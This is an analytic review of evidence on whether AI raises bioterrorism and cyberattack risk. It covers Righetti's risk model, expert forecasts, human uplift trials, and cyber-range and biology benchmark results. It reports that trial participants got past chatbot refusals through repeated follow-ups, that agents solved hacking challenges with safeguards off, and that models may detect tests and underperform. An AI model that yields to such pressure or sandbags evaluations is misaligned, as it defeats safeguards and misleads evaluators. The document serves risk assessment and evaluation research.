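The main result assumes that future AI passes two thresholds and that nobody adds safeguards in response. One threshold concerns laboratory work, and AI passes the other if it helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of national security judges rates as satisfactory. Under these assumptions, the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to about 1.0%. Righetti is 90% confident that the first figure lies between 0.02% and 1.4%, and the second between 0.15% and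 13%. The ranges overlap a great deal, but he is much surer that the risk would rise than of its level before or after.

Median expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion a year. In another scenario, where AI also helps identify more dangerous viruses, the probability is 1.3% and expected deaths reach 52,000.

Passing the planning threshold doesn't change any number in the model. Righetti assumes that AI would make the rest of the operation easier, but that the people who reached that stage with AI's help would be less capable on average than those who reach it now. He treats the two effects as canceling out, which they might, but he doesn't estimate either one.

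Although the central values give the wrong totals, they do reproduce the sevenfold increase, so they can show roughly where it comes from:

- Raising only the graduates' laboratory success from 1% to 11% makes the risk about 2.9 times as high.
- Also doubling the specialists' success and multiplying everyone else's by ten brings this to 4.2 times.
- Also doubling the number of graduates and others who try brings it to 7 times.

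More than half of the increase therefore depends on assumptions about how AI would affect other people's skills and whether more people would want to try. In the same calculation, specialists account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI. With AI, their share falls to a fifth, and graduates account for 60%.

### An experiment can supply one of the numbers

The laboratory threshold is the most useful part of the model for measuring uplift, because Righetti defines it as the result of a trial. AI meets the threshold if a randomized experiment finds that it raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a virus of a given difficulty within three months. The comparison group has the internet and AI roughly as good as the best of 2023. An uplift trial can therefore provide one of the model's inputs, so experts don't have to guess what a benchmark score means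 for real attackers.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that this step is necessary because capability scores are inputs to a risk model, not measures of risk. They leave out factors such as who the attackers are and how the harm would come about. A trial result is also only an input, for the same reason. Ten more successful graduates in every 100 would matter far more if many people wanted to attack than if nobody did.

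Righetti adds the trial's 10 percentage points to the graduates' success rate, which probably overstates AI's effect. Participants in the trial would have three months, but he estimates that only about a third of the people who would spend a month on an attack would continue that long. If AI raised the success rate of only that third by 10 points, the rate for the whole group would rise by about three points. It could rise by more if AI also helped people succeed sooner, or if those who continued longer gained more.

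### Eleven reviewers broadly agreed, after reading his estimates

Righetti paid six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) to review a draft and make their own estimates. The experts included Gary Ackerman, who studies terrorists' use of unconventional weapons; Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist who owns a security consultancy; and Kathleen Vogel, who has written about whether fears of biological weapons are exaggerated. Righetti deliberately chose experts with different published views.

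The reviewers' median estimate was that the annual probability would rise from 0.1% (range 0.01% to 1%) to 0.6% (range 0.1% to 3.3%). This is close to Righetti's result, but the reviewers had already read his reasoning and numbers, which may have pulled their answers toward his, as he acknowledges. Some pairs of reviewers still disagreed so much that their ranges for the same factor didn't overlap.

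The experts seem to agree less with Righetti about deaths than about probability. Their median estimate rose only 40%, from 5,000 deaths a year to 7,000, while his rose sevenfold. With six people, one answer can move the median a lot, so the smaller increase isn't strong evidence against him. But it does show that people can agree on the probability and still disagree on how much harm AI would add.

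Several reviewers also questioned the structure of the model. Three thought it too speculative to assume that AI would lead more people to try. Another couldn't separate success in the laboratory from success in the rest of the operation. Righetti had warned reviewers that people who multiply the probabilities of many steps often get too low an estimate, because they forget that anyone who has completed a hard step is probably unusually capable. One reviewer objected that a good scientist might still be terrible at keeping a secret.

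### Forecasters expected AI to pass tests later and help beginners more

In a larger survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 top forecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of specialists on a virology troubleshooting test.

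Most participants didn't expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but the researchers found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey implied that the risk was now five times as high.

A later survey suggests that experts didn't draw that conclusion. In Parry, Williams and colleagues' *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, 77 forecasters and experts again gave a median of 0.3% for a similar outbreak in 2028. Some may not have known about o3's score, or the new group may have doubted that the test was good evidence about real attacks. In either case, answers to "what if" questions are a poor guide to what experts will believe once the condition comes true.

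The later survey also asked participants to predict the results of a trial in which beginners attempted laboratory tasks with or without AI. The median prediction was that 27% would succeed with AI, but only 5.2% did. Virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off with a prediction of 40%, while superforecasters predicted 16%. The result had little effect on participants' estimates of the overall risk. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing it, 30 kept their estimate, 26 lowered it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

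Parry and colleagues then asked how possible results of future trials would change the risk. If 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate of the risk was 0.7%, about double the estimate if AI made no difference. In Righetti's model, a gain half that size increases the risk sevenfold. The two estimates aren't fully comparable, because the survey included laboratory accidents and the trial tested only part of the work, while Righetti's scenario also includes help with planning. Still, the difference suggests that his model may be too sensitive to trial results.

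In support of his estimate, Righetti points to answers from the 2025 survey in which the risk rose from 0.3% to about 2%, similar to his own increase. This supports his estimate less than an independent survey would, because he helped write the study, used its answers when choosing several of his factors, and recruited his five superforecasters from its best respondents.

The 2025 survey also estimated how much safeguards would help. The median expert thought the annual risk would be 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, but would fall to 0.4% if AI companies made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required suppliers of genetic material to check customers and orders. Righetti's headline figures don't account for such safeguards.

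### Should anyone put numbers on something unprecedented?

Critics have good reason to doubt these estimates. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes existing studies of the subject as new, often speculative, and limited in their methods and transparency. Precise numbers can make these weaknesses harder to see. For instance, Righetti puts the lower end of his range for annual deaths at 146, although several of the inputs behind it could be wrong by a factor of ten.

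Past forecasts of terrorism aren't reassuring either. In a survey published by the US senator Richard Lugar in 2005, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. Insurgents in Iraq used chlorine in several attacks, but there was no attack on the scale of the 2001 hijackings. Whether the predicted attack happened depends on what counts as one, and a single outcome can't prove a 50% forecast wrong.

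Ten years without such an epidemic would be very weak evidence about whether Righetti was right. The chance of seeing none in that time is 98.5% if the annual probability is 0.15%, and still 90% if AI has raised it to 1%.

Defenders reply that people make an estimate even when they refuse to state a number. An AI company that releases a model without extra safeguards is assuming that attacks are unlikely or wouldn't do much harm, whether or not it writes down a probability. Righetti, like SaferAI, values explicit numbers because they expose disagreements, and he published an interactive version of his model so that readers can try their own assumptions.

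Righetti's figures are too uncertain for a company to judge whether the risk is above or below a precise limit, but they help show which assumptions matter. In his model, changing only the graduates' chance of laboratory success to 10% keeps expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and changing only the share willing to attack to one per million keeps them below 33,000. Changing both pushes expected deaths above 100,000 a year. A laboratory trial can measure a change in the graduates' chance of success but not in their willingness to attack.

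## What have trials with human participants found?

Most of the uplift estimates described so far depend on someone's judgment of how much AI would help an attacker. In an uplift trial, researchers measure the help directly by giving AI to some people but not others, setting them all the same work, and comparing the results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies that AI improves performance, which the evidence doesn't always support. In two of the trials below, a group with AI did slightly worse than the group without it.

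### How an uplift trial works

Suppose researchers want to know whether AI helps beginners make a wedding cake. They recruit 200 people who have never baked and randomly assign each to one of two groups. Everyone gets a kitchen, a deadline and ordinary internet access, but only one group gets AI. Judges score the cakes without knowing who made them.

Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. If people chose their own group, the most enthusiastic bakers might all choose AI, which would make AI look more useful than it is. The group with only the internet provides the baseline. Blind scoring stops the judges' opinions of AI from affecting the marks.

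A trial about attacks has to use a harmless stand-in task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first checking that people's results on the stand-in account for at least a quarter of the variation in their results on other, similar tasks.

Anyone scoring "decorate the cake" for exposure has to assume that the user will ask a sensible question and can follow the answer. A trial tests those assumptions because its results include people who never think to ask, lose a day to bad advice, or give up. If the stand-in covers a whole project, the trial also measures the final result, so nobody has to decide how the tasks combine.

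People vary a lot, so a small trial can't tell a modest effect from luck. A result that isn't statistically significant could easily have arisen by chance, but that doesn't show that AI made no difference. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. They also want trials to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern.

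Trials with human participants need many people. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks that invited more than 7,000 people. Over 2,000 registered, and the researchers ended up with 527 usable teams. An even split across four subjects and three experimental conditions would put about 44 teams in each combination.

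### Early trials tested plans on paper

In January 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the research organization RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Teams playing attackers wrote plans, some using only the internet and others also using one of two language models. Experts rated how workable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference between teams with and without a model. Teams with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly higher. All the plans had serious flaws.

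The study had 36 participants in twelve teams, four teams per condition, so one unusually good team could have changed the result. The models also refused some requests. OpenAI published a larger trial the same month, with 50 PhD biologists and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, but these differences weren't statistically significant either.

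Both trials are now mainly of historical interest because the models they used were much weaker than today's. They also scored written work, and a plan that impresses a judge may still fail when someone tries to carry it out.

### The Active Site trial put beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), describes the largest public trial of laboratory work. Their organization, the American nonprofit Active Site, gave 153 beginners eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt harmless versions of the work involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Righetti, who built the model of bioterrorism described earlier, helped run the trial.

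Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI before learning which group they were in. They then had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They were given a goal for each task but no instructions, and they couldn't ask other people for help.

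Two couriers who played no part in the scoring collected the samples, and staff mixed the two groups' samples together before assessing them. The researchers had also registered their main outcome in advance, so they couldn't pick the most striking result afterwards. The main outcome was the share of people who completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus.

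Four people with AI managed this, against five without it. The table gives the success rates for each task, as reported in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, and for the three core tasks together:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
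| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The success rate for the core tasks with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with effects ranging roughly from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

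The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells. People with AI succeeded more often, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants. Among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, and this difference was statistically significant. People with AI also finished this task about six days sooner.

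After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore plausible, but a fivefold one, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of a worrying effect, looks very unlikely for these models and users. A rough calculation from the raw counts suggests that AI's effect on the completion rate for the core tasks was between a fall of 10 percentage points and a rise of 7. Even the upper end is below Righetti's 10-point threshold, although that threshold applies to graduates with more time.

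The trial was less informative than its designers had hoped because so few people succeeded. They had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Outside experts had overestimated both beginners and AI. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the median virologist expected 30% of the internet-only group to finish.

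Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Participants who used AI more heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong.

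### Much of the advice was wrong

These results could mean that beginners lacked the manual skill to follow good advice, or that the advice was bad. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reported evidence that bad advice was a large part of the problem. The three and a colleague, working for RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, read the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task.

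Before the hands-on work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way to join them. They could do this entirely on a computer, so an exposure rubric would probably have rated it as work that AI could speed up. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials asked for the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most of the others failed at the hands-on work.

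The notebooks, however, showed that many people had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces, and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on work was as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56).

Bad advice doesn't explain every failure, since 17 people failed even with the right pieces and method. If all 60 people in the AI group had started correctly and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. The gain would be smaller if the people who chose badly were also less capable in general. These counts cover only the AI group, so a researcher would need the same counts for the other group to find out whether bad advice left people worse off than searching the web.

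SecureBio and RAND found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They think a new trial could show more uplift. The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey, who answered before this reanalysis, expected only 7% of the AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts may be too low if wrong advice was a major obstacle in 2025.

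### Beginners gained far more on a computer

Models of the same generation helped much more with tasks that required no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, some lasting up to 13 hours. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

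*Novice Uplift?*, a critical review of the study, points out that this means accuracy of about 17% with AI and 5% without it. Those figures give a ratio of 3.4, so the published ratio presumably includes a statistical adjustment. The study was also less rigorous than the Active Site trial. Ten people without a scientific background answered most of the written questions, alternating between having AI and not having it, while 47 people with technical training typically did one long task each.

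On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, beginners with AI beat experts who had only the internet. But the experts had less time, 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so this doesn't show that the beginners would have beaten them with equal time.

The AI models working alone often scored higher than the beginners using them. Some beginners would have done better by copying the model's answer, which is a good reason to include the AI-alone condition that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. Average users may therefore show less uplift than people who know when to trust the model. In a laboratory, though, copying the answer is not enough, because someone still has to do the work.

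### Chatbots left most would-be hackers stuck, but agents did not need their help

Hacking might be a better test of what AI can do for a beginner than tasks that require laboratory skills. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, commissioned RAND to run a trial with 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. Only half had AI, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The participants attempted three sequences of linked challenges on practice systems, each representing an entire cyberattack.

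Nearly everyone failed the harder sequences, with or without AI. On the easiest sequence, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with a technical background. The results for complete sequences were generally not statistically significant, so the trial gives only weak evidence that AI helped novices more.

Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. These figures weren't significant either. If AI lets some slower people finish who would otherwise have given up, comparing only finishers will understate how much time it saves.

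Unlike the models in the Active Site trial, these models often refused to help. Half of the participants with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups to get past a refusal. The results therefore reflect the safeguards as well as the models' abilities.

RAND's researchers then tried the same challenges with Claude Code, an AI agent that can write and run programs instead of only giving advice. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with models available in April 2026, Claude Code solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The 2025 participants had been given eight hours.

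Researchers operated Claude Code themselves, using simple instructions that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking and stepping in only when a program got stuck. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone able to install Claude Code could have done the same. They didn't test this in a human trial comparing novices who used Claude Code with a group that didn't have it.

That inference seems sound for these challenges, though some beginners might struggle with the installation or not notice that a program was stuck. One model also used progress left by another, so not every attempt started from scratch. Real targets may also have people defending them, unlike the practice systems. But these reservations are small compared with the change from almost nobody succeeding in eight hours to an agent succeeding in one. Novices using a chatbot had to understand its advice and carry it out, while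 an agent does most of that itself.

### Is hands-on skill a barrier or just a delay?

Many people who doubt that AI will help beginners make biological weapons appeal to tacit knowledge. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, October 2026) distinguishes physical skills that are hard to put into words, expert judgment that people could write down but usually don't, and knowledge that a team shares. A chatbot may be able to supply some of the expert judgment, but users still have to practice the physical skills themselves.

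Some of the evidence for a serious barrier is historical. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that even well-funded government programs struggled to reproduce work that others had already done, because the know-how didn't transfer easily. Aum Shinrikyo's failure fits this view, as does the Active Site trial, in which most participants failed even with models that had outscored virologists on written questions. Hong and colleagues suggest that some skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are easier to learn by watching than by reading, which would explain why YouTube was popular with participants.

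Jia and colleagues at SecureBio argue that people exaggerate the skill barrier by lumping easy skills together with hard ones. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. They think learning to follow a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to causing harm need only the basic skills. As evidence that many people have these skills, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international genetic engineering competition each year.

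Those figures show that many people can learn laboratory work, but most students have teachers who correct their mistakes. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments give too much weight to tacit knowledge. They describe a case closer to that of a lone attacker, in which a Norwegian ultranationalist carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. One determined person can sometimes manage difficult work, but he is well known because he succeeded, and chemistry may not be a good guide to biology.

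The trials support parts of both views. In the Active Site trial, 55% of the internet-only group learned to grow cells within eight weeks. Hong and colleagues say this challenges the assumption that the task would be hard without a mentor, although they had assumed a rate of 53% when planning the trial. On the DNA task, 31 of the 60 people who requested materials were using the wrong pieces or method, so their failure doesn't show that they lacked manual skill. RAND's novices also struggled with hacking, which requires no manual skill. Beginners in both trials may instead have lacked the judgment to recognize bad advice and decide what to try next.

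Still, the manual work clearly stopped some people, including many of the 17 who failed despite having the right pieces and method. For basic techniques, the need for hands-on skill seems more likely to delay people than to stop them permanently. A delay can still prevent attacks if most would-be attackers give up within a few months, as Righetti expects.

Automation could eventually remove some of the manual work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a Chinese laboratory where AI agents plan experiments and operate the equipment. People still had to set it up, restock it and fix some faults. The experiments didn't test how much a beginner could accomplish there.

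### What the trials leave out

The Active Site trial lasted eight weeks, which is long for an experiment but perhaps not for an attacker. Someone with a year could make more mistakes, learn from them and get better at using AI. The participants also did not have to find money, buy equipment, set up a laboratory or keep their work secret. AI might help with some of those tasks, and failing at any of them could stop an attacker who would have succeeded in the trial.

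Motivation could bias the results in either direction. A volunteer has less reason to persist than someone committed to causing harm. But Active Site paid its participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and they attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions. A real attacker working alone and afraid of arrest might give up much sooner. RAND found that AI helped novices most with the first questions in each sequence, and thinks this help may have given them some basic skills and the motivation to continue. If so, a trial that pays everyone to keep attending could miss part of AI's effect.

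Most of these trials studied beginners, but the man who led Aum's biological program had scientific training. People with some relevant skill can ask better questions and spot more wrong answers, so they may gain more from AI and need less help to become dangerous. In a 2026 trial that Anthropic described in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs averaged 0.64 out of 1 on planning tasks with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, although no plan was fully workable. The trial tested only planning, and comparable public trials of experts doing laboratory work are lacking.

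The speed of AI progress is an even bigger problem for these trials. In an essay for the evaluation organization METR (2026), Righetti notes that AI companies released four leading models while the Active Site trial was running. The trial's results came out six months after it ended. RAND published its cyber trial in May 2026, and four weeks later its researchers showed that newer AI could solve all the challenges.

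Righetti proposes running large trials about every six months and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on each new model. He says finding people who can organize such a trial is a bigger obstacle than money. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with his figure of $2.9 million for one leading set of biology test questions. His plan assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a trial finds a problem, which it can't do once anyone can download the model.

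Vaccaro and colleagues suggest filling the gaps between trials with a statistical formula that predicts uplift from a model's benchmark scores. This might work once there are enough trials to fit the formula, but there are very few so far, and they differ in their participants, tasks and safeguards. Researchers who fit a formula to these trials could easily mistake the effect of one of those differences for an effect of better AI.

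### More progress on the steps, but no more finished projects

The Active Site trial measured both the individual tasks and the whole project, so it offers a rare test of whether task scores predict success on the whole project. Hong and colleagues recorded 22 steps within the last four tasks. For 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group reached the step, but fewer people in the AI group completed all three core tasks.

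AI changed the success rates on the three core tasks by +14, −2 and +6 percentage points. The average gain of 6 points does not reflect the 1.4-point fall in the share of people who completed all three.

Multiplying the success rates, as if the tasks were independent, doesn't accurately predict how many people complete all three tasks either. It gives 2.0% for people with AI (0.69 × 0.16 × 0.18) and 1.2% for people without it (0.55 × 0.18 × 0.12). The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, so the prediction was far too low for both groups and wrongly put the group with AI ahead.

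One reason is that the same people tended to succeed more than once. Participants had to grow cells before they could attempt to produce a virus. Based on the percentages, about nine people in the internet-only group produced one, and five of them also completed the DNA task. If the two tasks had been unrelated, fewer than two of the nine would have done so. SaferAI's cyber models avoid this mistake because each step's probability assumes success at the previous one.

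Even such conditional rates are hard to compare between groups. The people who reach a late step with AI may be less skilled on average than those who reach it without AI, as Righetti assumes of would-be attackers. Their lower skill would then reduce the AI group's success rate and make AI look less useful at that step than it is.

Chance may explain why the AI group was behind on the whole project, since only nine people in the trial completed it. Active Site notes that one or two lucky participants could change the result. In a statistical model that combined the tasks, AI was estimated to make completing the core tasks 1.32 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.69 to 2.35, so the gains on individual steps may well carry over to the whole project. A much larger trial could settle whether they do.

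In RAND's cyber trial, chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between uplift on individual questions and uplift on complete attacks. AI helped novices most at the beginning of each sequence, but almost nobody finished the harder ones. An average that weighted every question equally would have counted that early progress as uplift, even though it led to almost no additional completed attacks.

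## What do capability evaluations and recorded AI-assisted attacks add?

Trials with people take months, so the first evidence about a new model usually comes from capability evaluations, which test what an AI system can do without a human user. These evaluations can't measure uplift by themselves, but some now have an AI carry out a long attack on a practice network to test whether it can combine tasks that it does well separately. Evidence on whether attackers use that ability comes from AI companies' records and criminals' conversations.

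### Single puzzles and whole networks

There are three levels of cyber evaluation. Question sets test knowledge. Single challenges, such as the capture-the-flag puzzles that DeepMind gave to Gemini, test whether a model can solve one self-contained problem. Cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks, test whether a model can complete a whole sequence of steps to reach a goal.

A range comes closest of these evaluations to testing whether a model can combine separate abilities. The model has to decide what to do next, keep track of what it has learned and recover from its own mistakes. A single challenge leaves less of this to the model because its designer has already picked out the problem.

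The UK AI Security Institute uses both kinds of test. It has 95 single challenges, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% on the expert-level ones, according to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic's Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026). The institute's range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it.

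Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that Mythos solved 73% of expert challenges but finished the 32-step simulated attack in only three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, never finished the attack, but it averaged 16 steps, so a score based on the average share of steps completed would give it 50%.

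Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, found a similar gap with a stronger model. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 20 of 22 individual challenges at least once, but averaged 59% on end-to-end scenarios. Some of that gap comes from the different scoring methods. A model that solves a challenge once in ten tries gets full credit if one success is enough, but only 10% if the score is an average. The one-success score is more relevant to an attacker who can retry freely, and the average is more relevant to one whose first failure would raise the alarm.

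### Two models solved the hardest range every time

After The Last Ones, the institute built harder ranges, including one called Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weak path that the designers left for models to find, and it follows many of the usual practices for defending a network.

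On December 1, 2026, the institute published the results in AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both of the models in the title, which are OpenAI's, compromised the network in every completed run without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin gives the times and costs:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
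| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra could still fail sometimes, despite its twelve successes in a row. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of the same result. Even 78% would be a very large improvement on Mythos's three in ten on a much easier network in April.

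The test conditions helped the models in several ways. The institute switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do. Nobody was defending the network, whereas a real security team would have had a median of 15.4 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours to notice GPT-6 Astra. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also explains that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra extra access, and with it a head start. The test would have to be repeated with the error fixed to show how much that mattered.

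These are good reasons to expect a lower success rate against a well-run company, but they give less reason to doubt that the models improved. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same help, the conditions can't explain why it failed every time while its successors sometimes succeeded.

### Scores go out of date within months

The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". The range took five months to build, and the new models solved it the first time the institute tested them. Someone who had judged OpenAI's models by GPT-5.6 Sol's result would have concluded that they couldn't solve it at all.

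Versions of a model released under the same name can score differently. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. With so few attempts, that rise alone could be luck, but the later version probably was better because it also finished an industrial range that no model had passed before, in three of ten attempts.

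The change from never to always on Zero Energy may still exaggerate how much the underlying skills improved. On FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that use real systems, Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. That increase, to about two and a half times as many, is large but much less dramatic than the one on Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra also solved none of the targets in the hardest tier.

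Both results could be right. Suppose an attack depends on 32 independent tasks and fails if any of them does. An attacker who gets each task right 90% of the time will succeed in 3% of attacks, while one who gets each task right 99% of the time will succeed in 72%. A modest gain in reliability on each task can therefore look like a sudden leap on the whole attack. The leap still matters, because an attacker usually needs the whole sequence to work.

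GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra now both solve Zero Energy every time, so its success rate can't show which is better or measure further progress. Time and cost can still show improvement, and the median cost was 61% lower for GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What the $168 pays for

At the $500,000 salary that DeepMind used to price past attacks, $168 would pay for about 42 minutes of a specialist's time. It seems very unlikely that a specialist could compromise a hardened network that quickly. But to measure uplift, a researcher would need to know how long skilled people with ordinary tools take on Zero Energy. For The Last Ones, the human figure is about 20 hours for a security professional, which would cost roughly $4,800 at the same salary.

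Costs in other tests are lower because the work is shorter. GPT-5.5 solved one difficult single challenge in under 11 minutes for $1.73, and RAND's researchers paid less than $20 for an agent to solve every challenge that most of their novices had failed. The reported cost also depends on which run a report quotes. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, less than a third of the median.

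The cost per success is also higher than the cost per attempt unless every attempt succeeds. A model that costs $100 per attempt and succeeds three times in ten costs about $333 per success, if failures have no other consequences.

The $168 estimate covers only model usage. It leaves out the people who set up the test, the work that would have been needed to gain the starting access, and a criminal group's other work, such as the recruiting and negotiating that Conti paid for. Making the break-in almost free could greatly increase the number of attacks if break-ins were the limiting step, but would increase it much less if the group was already short of negotiators.

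### Biology scores are further from real attacks

An AI can carry out most of a hacking operation on a computer, but much of the work in biology is physical, so biological evaluations test only some of what an attacker would need. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews the research on these evaluations, mostly to examine how far their results are from an estimate of real-world risk.

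A high benchmark score implies a higher risk only if the test measures useful knowledge, the model can pass this knowledge on to a person, the person can act on it, and a lack of knowledge was what stopped the person before. One of the middle two conditions failed in the Active Site trial, where most beginners didn't complete the laboratory work even with help from strong models.

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* describes problems with the first link. One is construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. A multiple-choice test on textbook biology may not be a good measure of the ability to coach someone through laboratory work. Another is leakage, where the answers were in a model's training data. The model may have memorized them, which makes its score too high. A model may also detect that it is being tested and perform below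 its ability in response, which makes its score too low. Because these errors go in opposite directions, assuming that scores are too high does not correct for them.

Many biology tests have also become too easy. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined eight AI companies' evaluations and found that models had quickly reached the top of the public benchmarks, including those meant to test practical laboratory skills. It concluded that the implications for risk were uncertain because the benchmarks almost always miss many complications of real work.

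Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used item response theory to find out which tasks still provide information. Researchers developed this method for exams taken by people. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is:

chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−a(ability − difficulty))

Here *a* describes how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one more unit of ability raises that to 73%. If the model's ability is already five units above the difficulty, one more unit raises the chance only from 99.3% to 99.8%, so the question can no longer show that the model has improved.

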